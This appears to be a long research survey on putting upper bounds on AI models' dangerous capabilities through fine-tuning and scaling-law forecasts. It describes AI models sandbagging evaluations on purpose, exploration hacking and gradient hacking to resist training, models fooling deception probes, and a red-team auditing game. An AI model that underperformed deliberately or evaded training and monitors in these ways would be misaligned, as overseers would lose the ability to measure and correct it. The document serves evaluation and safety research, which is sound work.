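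Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains the guarantee using chess. Fine-tuning on expert games brings a model up to the level of the games or the level at which it can imitate them, whichever is lower. A model that still plays worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games was therefore probably below grandmaster level to begin with. The trained score is an upper bound only if it falls clearly short of the demonstrations, because a model that matches the grandmasters after training might have been far better than them all along.

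Even a clear shortfall can mislead, because the best method for a person may not be the best one for a model. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people doing the same tasks. Redwood Research considers a model that fails at hacking after training on human examples but could succeed by breaking the work into different steps. Such a model would seem less capable after training than it is, even without trying to deceive anyone, so the third step of the argument fails for it.

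An answer key doesn't remove this difficulty. The key is always correct, so the demonstrations cannot be too weak, but it gives only the final letter. A model that needs to write two pages of reasoning before choosing a letter learns from the key to choose at once, so the bound applies only to what the model can do without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes this kind of fine-tuning because a developer who reads a model's written reasoning wants to know which dangerous things it can do without any. To bound what the model can do with written reasoning, evaluators would need examples of good reasoning. For the long reasoning that current models produce, the only affordable source is usually another model of the same kind.

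While models are roughly at human level, developers can compensate by putting more effort into demonstrations. A person may spend a week demonstrating something an agent does in five minutes, and the person's work is often better. But this is expensive, so there will be few demonstrations, and it stops working where the model has an ability that people lack. Hiding messages in innocent-looking text is a plausible example. A model may be much better at some ways of doing this than at others, and people can't write the right demonstrations because they don't know which ways those are.

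### Tasks that people can check but not do

Reinforcement learning might fill that gap, since it requires only a way to check whether the model has done the task. One hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training techniques can get a model that is not wildly superhuman to do any task that it is capable of and that people can check. The usual example is a computer that its owners do not know how to break into. They could tell if a model had broken in, because only then could it make a blue banana appear on the screen. They suspect that the model could do this but would be strongly averse to doing so. According to the hypothesis, they can probably train it to make the banana appear.

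If that were true in general, evaluators could put an upper bound on almost any ability whose results they can check. The argument is that the model's weights already contain the knowledge and checking the results provides a training signal, so training only has to get the model to use what it knows. Evaluators are in a stronger position than an employer with a disloyal employee, because the employer cannot adjust the employee's brain a little each time the work improves.

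The objection to this bound is exploration hacking. If the model deliberately attempts only break-ins that fail, and nobody knows what a successful one looks like, training has nothing to reinforce. Defenders of the bound reply that the model cannot be sure what people know. If it fails at a task people can demonstrate, they can fine-tune it on their examples, which may change the goals it was trying to protect. It would then be safer for the model to cooperate unless it was certain that nobody could do the task.

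This reply may well be right about many tasks, but the bound would then depend on the model's uncertainty and its view of the risks instead of the strength of the training. That uncertainty and view are hard to know from outside. The "rare exceptions" matter for the same reason. Someone who wants useful work from a model can tolerate exceptions, because the successes are still useful, but an evaluator who wants to infer inability from a failure has to know in advance that the task isn't an exception.

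A weaker version of the hypothesis covers only tasks that people can already do. It is much easier to defend, because people can demonstrate these tasks and the model can be trained on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues found a similar difference in models they had deliberately trained to avoid exploring. Several of these models kept scoring low throughout reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the ability.

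### Whether training removes what it punishes

If the model holds back during training and the training signal penalises this, a few examples should be enough to remove the behaviour, because a rule like "this is a test, so do badly" is simple and only suppresses an ability the model already has. Refusals are similarly easy to remove. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests. In their own experiments, every suppression method that left the model's general abilities intact was undone within 16 training steps, and the model recovered more than 30 percentage points on the biology quiz.

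Redwood Research points out that fine-tuning might entirely remove a model's tendency to hold back, or might only teach it not to hold back on questions like those it was trained on. Either is enough for a test on similar questions, but the difference matters if a developer wants to apply the result to another kind of task.

Holding back is harder to train away when it is rare. If a model holds back on one training example in 1,000, fixing this raises its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a short training run may not fix it. This is harmless if the evaluator only cares about the average, but not if success on any one of 1,000 tasks would be dangerous, such as producing a single working exploit.

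Skills that a model picks up while it works raise a different problem, because fine-tuning may be unable to bring them out even when the model is capable of them. A future model might learn on the job for a month by updating some internal memory, having learned how to do this in much shorter training episodes. Fine-tuning it directly on month-long episodes could be impractical, partly because training across very long sequences tends not to converge.

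Some evidence suggests that learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning are not interchangeable. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), models given new information in the prompt often applied it more flexibly than models fine-tuned on the same information. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for artificial languages, fine-tuning instead did better on examples like those in training and about equally well on unfamiliar ones. The result on familiar examples is the relevant one for a test on held-out questions from the same distribution, and it supports the argument. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a task can also weaken a model's ability to learn from its prompt, so the fine-tuned model may do worse than the original when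 both are given a manual in the prompt. Evaluators can guard against this with little extra work by testing both models with and without the manual and taking the highest of the four scores.

### The case that gradient hacking is hard

In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger introduced the idea that a deceptive model could protect its goals by making any change to them worsen its performance. Training keeps only the changes that improve performance, so the goals would survive. The model would have to predict how small changes to its weights would affect its thinking, then reshape its thinking accordingly. People cannot do anything similar, and Hubinger suspects that models will not be able to for a long time. He thinks it might be quite easy, however, for models that can store their commitments in a database or edit their own weights.

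*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls gradient hacking highly unlikely before models can reason at length in their activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to each output) without writing anything down. It also describes a test in which evaluators fine-tune a model on some task with and without an instruction to resist the fine-tuning, then compare the results. If the instruction keeps the score low, the model can resist. If it makes no difference, the evaluators have learned little, because a model that could resist might choose not to show it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises the more general worry that gradient hacking is an ability that might defeat the techniques for finding out what abilities a model has.

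Attempts to produce gradient hacking have had little success. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion among volunteers who tried to construct an example by hand and found neither a good one nor a proof that none exists. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* speculates that the Anthropic model shaped its own values for the better during training.

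The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* approaches the question from another direction, by looking at people who try to do what a gradient hacker would do. Researchers in tamper resistance want to publish a model's weights in a state that fine-tuning cannot easily change, so that nobody can train the safeguards away. One of their methods, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. The argument has three steps:

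1. A tamper-resistance researcher has every option that the model has and many more. The model can affect only its own internal computations and outputs, while the researcher controls the optimiser, the data and the weights.
2. Researchers with all these advantages have not found weights that resist. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo TAR.
3. So a model of roughly human ability would find it hard too.

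The measurements support the second step. In Che and colleagues' experiments, TAR was the only method that resisted very short fine-tuning, with one attack in nine raising the quiz score by more than ten points. But the model lost most of its fluency, scoring 0.12 on a test of written answers where the original scored 0.78. A model that impaired would not last long in deployment, so hiding its abilities would serve no purpose. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple variations on the usual fine-tuning attacks also defeat TAR and a newer method, SEAM.

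The post lists several things this argument leaves out. Failing to find resistant weights doesn't show that there are none. Tamper resistance is a young field, and its methods will probably improve. Researchers usually apply these methods to a finished model, whereas a scheming model might emerge earlier in training and have longer to prepare. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) achieved more lasting resistance by removing dangerous material from the data before training, but a model can't choose its training data in that way. The argument also assumes that the model isn't much cleverer than the researchers.

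The comparison between options also has a weakness. Researchers have more options than the model, so they could in principle reach any weights it could reach, but they might not look in the right place, and the model might know something about its own workings that they do not. The post reduces this worry by considering only human-level models, for which meta-learning, the technique TAR uses to train against simulated attacks, is a large advantage.

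A commenter on the post suggests that a model could use exploration hacking during earlier reinforcement learning to reach a state in which later supervised fine-tuning has no effect. Research on tamper resistance doesn't directly address this, because the researchers weren't trying to produce such a state through reinforcement learning. The question matters in practice because the post's contributors had used supervised fine-tuning to put an upper bound on how well models could recognise their own text. That bound was part of a safety case for having one untrusted model monitor another, and the safety case still lacked a reason to rule out gradient hacking.

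For current models, the case against gradient hacking is decent but indirect. No one has found an example, there is a plausible account of why it is difficult, and people trying to do something easier have had poor results. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases* takes the same view and says that the hypothesis still needs testing.

### When training teaches the skill

Fine-tuning can also overestimate what the original model can do. Half of a set of biology questions may contain facts that help with the other half, and a model that learns them in fine-tuning will score higher on the other half than the original could with any prompt.

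A fine-tuned model's score is still a valid upper bound when it overestimates what the original model can do. If the original would have scored 40% at best and the fine-tuned model scores 55%, the bound of 55% is correct but looser than necessary. A loose bound can cause a false alarm. If the dangerous level lies between the two scores, such as at 50%, the developer restricts a model that posed no danger.

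When a bound is too loose, developers will want to tighten it by training on fewer examples, on tasks further from the target, or for fewer steps. Each of these changes also makes the training less likely to stop the model from failing deliberately. The information measures described earlier may eventually help developers find a good compromise.

A developer whose model scores 55% may say that the training taught the model the extra 15 points, and sometimes that will be true. But an evaluator who accepts this explanation after seeing the score has given up the bound, just as a claim that sets no limit on training is empty. A developer who wants to subtract what the training taught has to fix the rule for doing so before the test, along with an independent measurement of how much the training taught. The developer could, for example, run the same fine-tuning on an older model that nobody suspects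 of having the skill and see how much its score rises.

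## What experiments show about training as an upper bound

Treating a trained score as an upper bound assumes that training undoes whatever makes a model hold back. Researchers can't check this on an ordinary model because they don't know what it could do if it weren't holding back. Instead, they hide a known ability in a test model and see whether training recovers it. Most use a password-locked model, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They measure the model's real ability by adding the password, then see how much of it an evaluator without the password can recover.

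Write $s_{\text{locked}}$ for the model's score without the password, $s_{\text{pw}}$ for its score with it, and $s_{\text{trained}}$ for its score after training, again without the password. The share recovered is then

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{pw}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

The trained score is an upper bound on the model's score with the password only if $r$ is at least 1. If $r$ is 0.8, an evaluator who relied on the trained score would underestimate the model. If $r$ is well above 1, the bound holds but is loose, perhaps because the training taught the model something new.

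### One example was often enough

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They locked open models of seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would work.

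The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On the tasks with long answers, a single example often restored most of the lost performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred examples, probably because one letter gives the model less information than a worked answer and is easier to memorise.

On three of the four tasks, training brought the models close to their scores with the password. On the fourth, explaining faulty programs, they stayed well below it, although their training examples were correct. Greenblatt and colleagues think the models could not imitate those explanations well, because training on explanations from a strong version of the same model closed the gap. An evaluator would not normally have explanations from a strong version, and without them would have set the bound too low.

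Worse examples lowered the result further. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their real ability, and more examples didn't help. This supports the premise that demonstrations must be at least as good as the model's own best work. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

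The experiments also included reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognise a correct answer but can't produce one. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 640 attempts and then trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and explaining programs. It did worse on maths, where the weak model that the locked model imitated hardly ever found a correct solution. When the locked model had learned to output random text, there was nothing to reinforce. Giving the model a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps, which supports Hubinger's advice to start with whatever examples people can produce.

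In these experiments the models found correct answers by chance, and none was deliberately avoiding success, unlike the models that Jang and colleagues later trained to resist reinforcement learning.

One objection is that the researchers added the locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially, so that more fine-tuning easily undoes it. In line with this, even training on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks. To test the objection, the team trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, applying a series of simple functions to four numbers, with the lock in place from the beginning. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

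A more serious difficulty is that a password-locked model follows a simple rule for when to show the hidden skill, and has practised that skill. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways and may be less "salient", meaning that the strong behaviour is less readily available when training begins. Training could then need many more examples. The team also made no special effort to make the locks hard to break.

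### When a prompt did better than training

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made their test models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to show a particular behaviour. Fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations as it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models. According to Jang and colleagues' summary of the results, fine-tuning was generally the most effective of the methods compared.

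Later results with the same kinds of test model are less favourable to fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on four locked versions of Mistral models, repeating each fine-tuning run five times. The results below are average accuracies in per cent. "Prefill" means writing the first words of the model's reply for it, and LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

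| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning (all weights) | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On both password-locked models, a prompt with five examples beat the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning, by about 19 points on one and 30 on the other. The trained bound allows for a margin $\epsilon$, but a margin of 30 points would make it useless. On the circuit-broken base model, the best prompt and the best fine-tuning scored nearly the same. Fine-tuning did better only on the circuit-broken instruct model, where every method in the table scored low.

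The cause was probably poor training. Scores varied widely between runs, with a spread of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from a pool of 400 multiple-choice questions, the format in which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples. Training could also bring out the abilities, since Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts only a few selected attention heads (components that pass information between words), reached 52% on both password-locked models with the same number of demonstrations.

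An evaluator who had run only the fine-tuning would have seen a score of 18% or 28% and no sign that anything was wrong. An easy safeguard is to run the best prompts as well. If the original model with any prompt beats the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning was inadequate and its score is not an upper bound. Passing this check does not show that the fine-tuning was adequate, because a fine-tuned model that beats every prompt may still score far below what better training would reach.

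Which method works better can also change from one model to another. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform. On MMLU questions, five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B to 73%, compared with an average of 64% for full fine-tuning. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the figures were 16% with the examples and 68% with fine-tuning. An evaluator can't predict from these results which method will do better on a new model, so the test should include both.

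### The auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute, working with researchers from Anthropic and the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ran a test in which the evaluators did not know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people each. The red team built five models, and the blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests.

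The red team also chose the tests, which were reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden string. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten points higher on at least one test when given its password. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the model it came from, but the red team could give it odd habits to mislead the blue team.

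To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that it was sandbagging if it was, and no more than 50% confident if it was harmless. The table gives their overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team built | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
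| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine the models' activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, Oak, and were suspicious of all three harmless ones. They wrote in their report that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models.

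Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the next-word probabilities of a real weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it made the ordinary mistakes of a small model. In an earlier trial game, the red team had used a cruder method for one sandbagging model, training it on answers from a model they had told to make mistakes. Errors such as subtracting 1 from a variable for no reason revealed that the trained model was sandbagging. Prompting did not expose Cedar either, because its scores rose less in response to new prompts than those of some harmless models.

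The blue team made the opposite mistake with Yew, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. Yew looked like a bigger model but had only a small model's abilities, and the team was 95% confident that it was hiding something. They had expected all the models to be stronger than the small one they were using for comparison, so Yew's weakness made them suspicious. A developer who truthfully says that a large model can't do something could face the same disbelief.

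#### What training brought back

Phase two lasted 80 person-hours and allowed training. For each test, the blue team could use up to sixteen correct demonstrations from a stronger model, but used only one, hoping that harmless models would then improve less. They trained each model many times on that example and kept the stage of training with the highest test score. Picking the highest score tends to inflate the result slightly, which is the safer error for an upper bound but makes harmless models look more suspicious.

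The single example was enough to unlock Cedar on its tests, and it raised Cedar's scores above those the password produced. The blue team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team also correctly cleared Maple, for two correct classifications out of five. But it misclassified Oak, which it had classified correctly in phase one. The team had no time to train any model on capture-the-flag, the only test where Oak held back. Training Oak on two other tests had not improved its capture-the-flag scores, so Oak did not appear to be sandbagging.

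After the game, once everyone knew the answers, the researchers trained Oak on one capture-the-flag demonstration. This raised its score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13, so $r$ was about 2.7. The bound held, since the trained score was above the score with the password, but it was loose and overstated how much Oak had been hiding. The researchers cannot say how much of the extra 22 points Oak learned from the demonstration and how much came from abilities it already had that the password did not reveal.

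In the final game, training on one correct demonstration from the test where an ability was hidden restored that ability in every case, although nobody showed this for Oak under blind conditions. Training on other tests worked for Cedar but not for Oak. After training on a single science answer, Cedar gained 17 points on capture-the-flag and 41 on tic-tac-toe. After training on one reasoning puzzle, Oak gained 7 points on the reasoning puzzles and none on capture-the-flag.

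Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But their models were holding back in every subject, so training on any of them discouraged the habit. Oak was not holding back on the reasoning puzzles, so training on them did not discourage it from holding back elsewhere. A scheming model that hides only its skill at collusion would be in the same situation, so a bound obtained by training on related tasks can be too low for the kind of model that evaluators worry about most.

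The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had recovered hidden abilities in earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the test scores mostly went down. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

#### Harmless models improved too

Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on the science questions after training on one example. The trusted small model gained as much on some of the reasoning puzzles after training on one example, even when that example came from the programming test instead. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. This training clearly taught a result without bringing out a skill, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win every time by repeating one memorised game.

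These gains made it hard to tell a sandbagging model from one that nobody had yet elicited well, so the blue team still did badly in a phase where their main method worked. But evaluators don't need to know why a model scored low before training to set an upper bound. They need only its score after training, which was high enough in every case where the researchers trained a sandbagging model on the right test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the target tests to remove possible sandbagging. They treat detecting it as a separate and harder problem.

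#### What the probes found

The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations and, in this case, score them for deception. To build one, the team told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, showed it true and false statements, and trained the probe to distinguish the resulting activations.

The probes gave Cedar unusually high deception scores on many tests, and no other model scored high so consistently. The scores fell when the researchers gave Cedar its password, although on tic-tac-toe the probes scored Cedar's good moves as more deceptive than its blunders. Used properly, the probes would have helped the blue team in phase one, but the team didn't trust them enough to let them outweigh the other evidence. The team had reasons for doubt. The double negatives that the red team had trained into Baobab and Oak repeatedly set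 off the probes. Maple's scores also looked too high, but only because the blue team had compared them with a small sample of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger one.

On Oak, the probe did not work. The blue team tested for this by telling each model to underperform by different amounts and checking whether its deception scores rose accordingly. Oak's scores didn't, so the team ignored its probe. After the game, the researchers built new probes for sandbagging, which did about as well as the original on Cedar but still failed on Oak. Oak hid one narrow skill, and only training on that skill exposed it. Neither the probes nor training on other tasks did.

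The researchers also tried adding random noise to the weights, on the theory that it might disrupt whatever makes a model hold back. At its best noise level, a model's score rose by an average of 9% on tests where it was sandbagging and 4% on tests where it was not. The results varied so much in both cases that the method couldn't be used to tell whether a model was sandbagging.

#### How much the game proves

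Taylor and colleagues say that the game gives no quantitative guarantee. It had only one blue team and, counting the trial game, ten models. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from Llama-3.3-70B. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals, since the latter might adapt their behaviour to resist the training. The tests had clear right answers, unlike open-ended work such as research, for which good demonstrations may not exist.

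A little arithmetic shows how far two models can take an evaluator. Let $q$ be the chance that training brings out a hidden ability when the model has one. If training fails to bring out an ability, the odds that the model really lacks it rise by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{unable})}{P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{able})} = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

This assumes that training never produces the ability in a model that lacks it. If $q$ is 0.9, the factor is 10, which is considerable evidence. But two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a $q$ as low as 0.22 (because $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$), which gives a factor of only about 1.3. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that $q$ is much higher for password-locked models, and most evaluators would be right to think so, but the game alone can't establish it. For a model that is sandbagging for its own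 reasons, $q$ is unknown.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI used training to estimate the most harm that others could do with the model, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

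OpenAI stated the elicitation budget unusually clearly. It assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI acted as this attacker, using its own best reinforcement learning methods.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and its scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialised questions, including some that required finding errors OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and a browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges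 for the final test.

They compared the results with o3, a stronger model whose weights OpenAI had not released, and with three open-weight models. The biology results were these:

| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
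| Long answers on making a biological threat | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |

The test with long answers shows why the training was necessary. The release version of gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for human experts. The trained model still scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the trained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

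In cybersecurity the training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the uncertainty in the measurement, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. When the models had to break into five simulated networks, all of the models, including o3, scored 0% unless they had hints.

Gpt-oss was probably not avoiding success when reinforcement learning failed to improve its performance. Demonstrations quickly brought back hidden skills in the password experiments, but gpt-oss did not improve when the team fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. The model also made ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding how long a command could run, wasting time on slow commands and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues think further training on hacking tasks did little because gpt-oss had already had extensive general training in using tools.

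They considered repeated attempts as well, since an attacker can simply try again. They fitted the share of challenges that the model would solve within $k$ attempts with the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent, and the formula is the usual one for at least one success in $k$ tries. A smaller $\alpha$ means that a model which has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so extra attempts help less. From the fitted curve, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses, but somebody breaking into a live system would probably attract attention long before the 367th attempt.

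#### What the comparison supports

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The main argument that gpt-oss is below High is that the trained model is on the whole no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

The training supports only the comparison between gpt-oss and o3. The judgement on o3 itself came from OpenAI's earlier evaluation, and the team did not put o3 through malicious fine-tuning. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public model. If the earlier evaluation had missed something, the conclusion about gpt-oss would be wrong too, however well the team had trained it. There was also less room for error in biology than in cybersecurity, because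 in July 2025, a month before the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Their second argument is about marginal risk, meaning how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already do with other open-weight models. The comparison is conservative because the other models had no malicious fine-tuning. Their worst case is therefore higher than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss adds less than the comparison implies. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if every developer relies on this argument to release a model slightly more capable than the last, each step looks small and the series could still reach a dangerous level.

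The claim covers attackers with roughly the assumed budget and the methods available in August 2025, but the team did not try everything such attackers might. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had got better results by having one agent plan and delegate work to others. Their training set included no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They also did not add back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's training data, and an attacker could add similar documents. They did not run malicious fine-tuning for a third danger in OpenAI's policy, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that more fine-tuning would not change this.

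Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum, and they fairly describe the result as a noisy estimate that contributed to the decision to release the model. It is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it measures what the model can do after changes an attacker could make.

### Abilities that nobody has observed

In every recovery experiment, the researchers had put the hidden ability there, or had at least confirmed it with a password, so they could measure how much of it a method recovered. For an ability that nobody has observed, there is no score with the password to compare against, so nobody can calculate $r$. An evaluator would have only the score the method reached and could not tell whether it had recovered the whole ability or half of it.

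The estimate of $q$, the chance that training brings out a hidden ability, is therefore based entirely on abilities that people could already recognise, demonstrate and test, which are probably the easiest to recover. There are no demonstrations of a skill that people have never seen, and evaluators may have no test that would reveal it. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges could reveal a hidden talent for those challenges, but not for a kind of attack they don't include.

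Researchers could improve on tests with planted abilities by using old models. A team would bound what a model from 2023 can do, using only the methods of 2023, and then compare the bound with what people have since gotten the model to do. This would test the method on abilities that nobody planted, and it would include the effect of later inventions. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that few natural cases of failed elicitation are known, so the sample would be small. It would also contain only abilities that somebody eventually found, so the measured success rate would be higher than the true one by an unknown amount.

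## Inferring a limit from smaller models

Testing a model directly, with or without fine-tuning, depends on that model showing what it can do. A developer can instead measure how well smaller or earlier models do on a dangerous task, fit a curve through their scores and use it to predict a larger model's score. The prediction doesn't depend on how the larger model behaves in a test, and it can be made before that model exists. Small models are also less likely to be capable of failing a test on purpose, so their scores are easier to trust.

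### From loss to scores

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss, or average surprise at the text, falls smoothly and predictably as models get more parameters, more text and more computing, and researchers call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a well-known one by Hoffmann and colleagues to put models on a common scale:

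$$\hat{L}(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other values from training runs. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and the other two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computing.

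A smooth loss curve doesn't determine the score on any particular task. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect only a tiny part of it. A model could learn to exploit a buffer overflow while its average loss hardly moved. Loss is still a useful measure of a model's progress. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that two models with the same loss tend to get similar scores on a task even if they differ in size. But evaluators have to measure the relation between loss and score separately for each task, and it may not be smooth.

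### The argument, with an invented example

The argument for an upper bound has four steps:

1. The scores of the smaller models on the task follow a curve that rises with training computing.
2. The larger model lies on the same curve, because the developer trained it in the same way.
3. The scatter of the smaller models around the curve shows how far the larger model might stray from it, which gives a prediction interval.
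4. If the top of that interval is below the dangerous level, the larger model is unlikely to reach that level.

Suppose a developer has five small models and tests each one so many times that sampling error hardly matters. All of these numbers are invented:

| Training computing (smallest model = 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 32 | 7% |
| 100 | 10% |

A success rate $p$ can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the developer fits a straight line to its log-odds instead. With $x$ as the base-10 logarithm of the computing, the best fit is

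$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.57 + 1.22\,x$$

A model trained with ten times the computation of the largest model tested has $x = 3$, and the line predicts a success rate of 29%. The five points lie close to the line, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 17% to 44%. If the dangerous level is 50%, the developer concludes that the model probably won't reach it. For a model trained with 100 times the computation, the interval runs from 36% to 77%, which includes the dangerous level, so the developer can't draw the same conclusion.

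The interval allows for scatter and for distance from the data, but it assumes that the line stays straight. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how accurate such predictions have been.

### How such predictions have done

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much harder it is to predict the scores of larger models than to fill in gaps between known results. The team collected about 56,000 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers, for 51 models in six families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's score from its family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt.

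| Results to predict | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 5 | 95% |
| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 13 | 70% |
| All results of the largest PaLM model | 27 | 15% |

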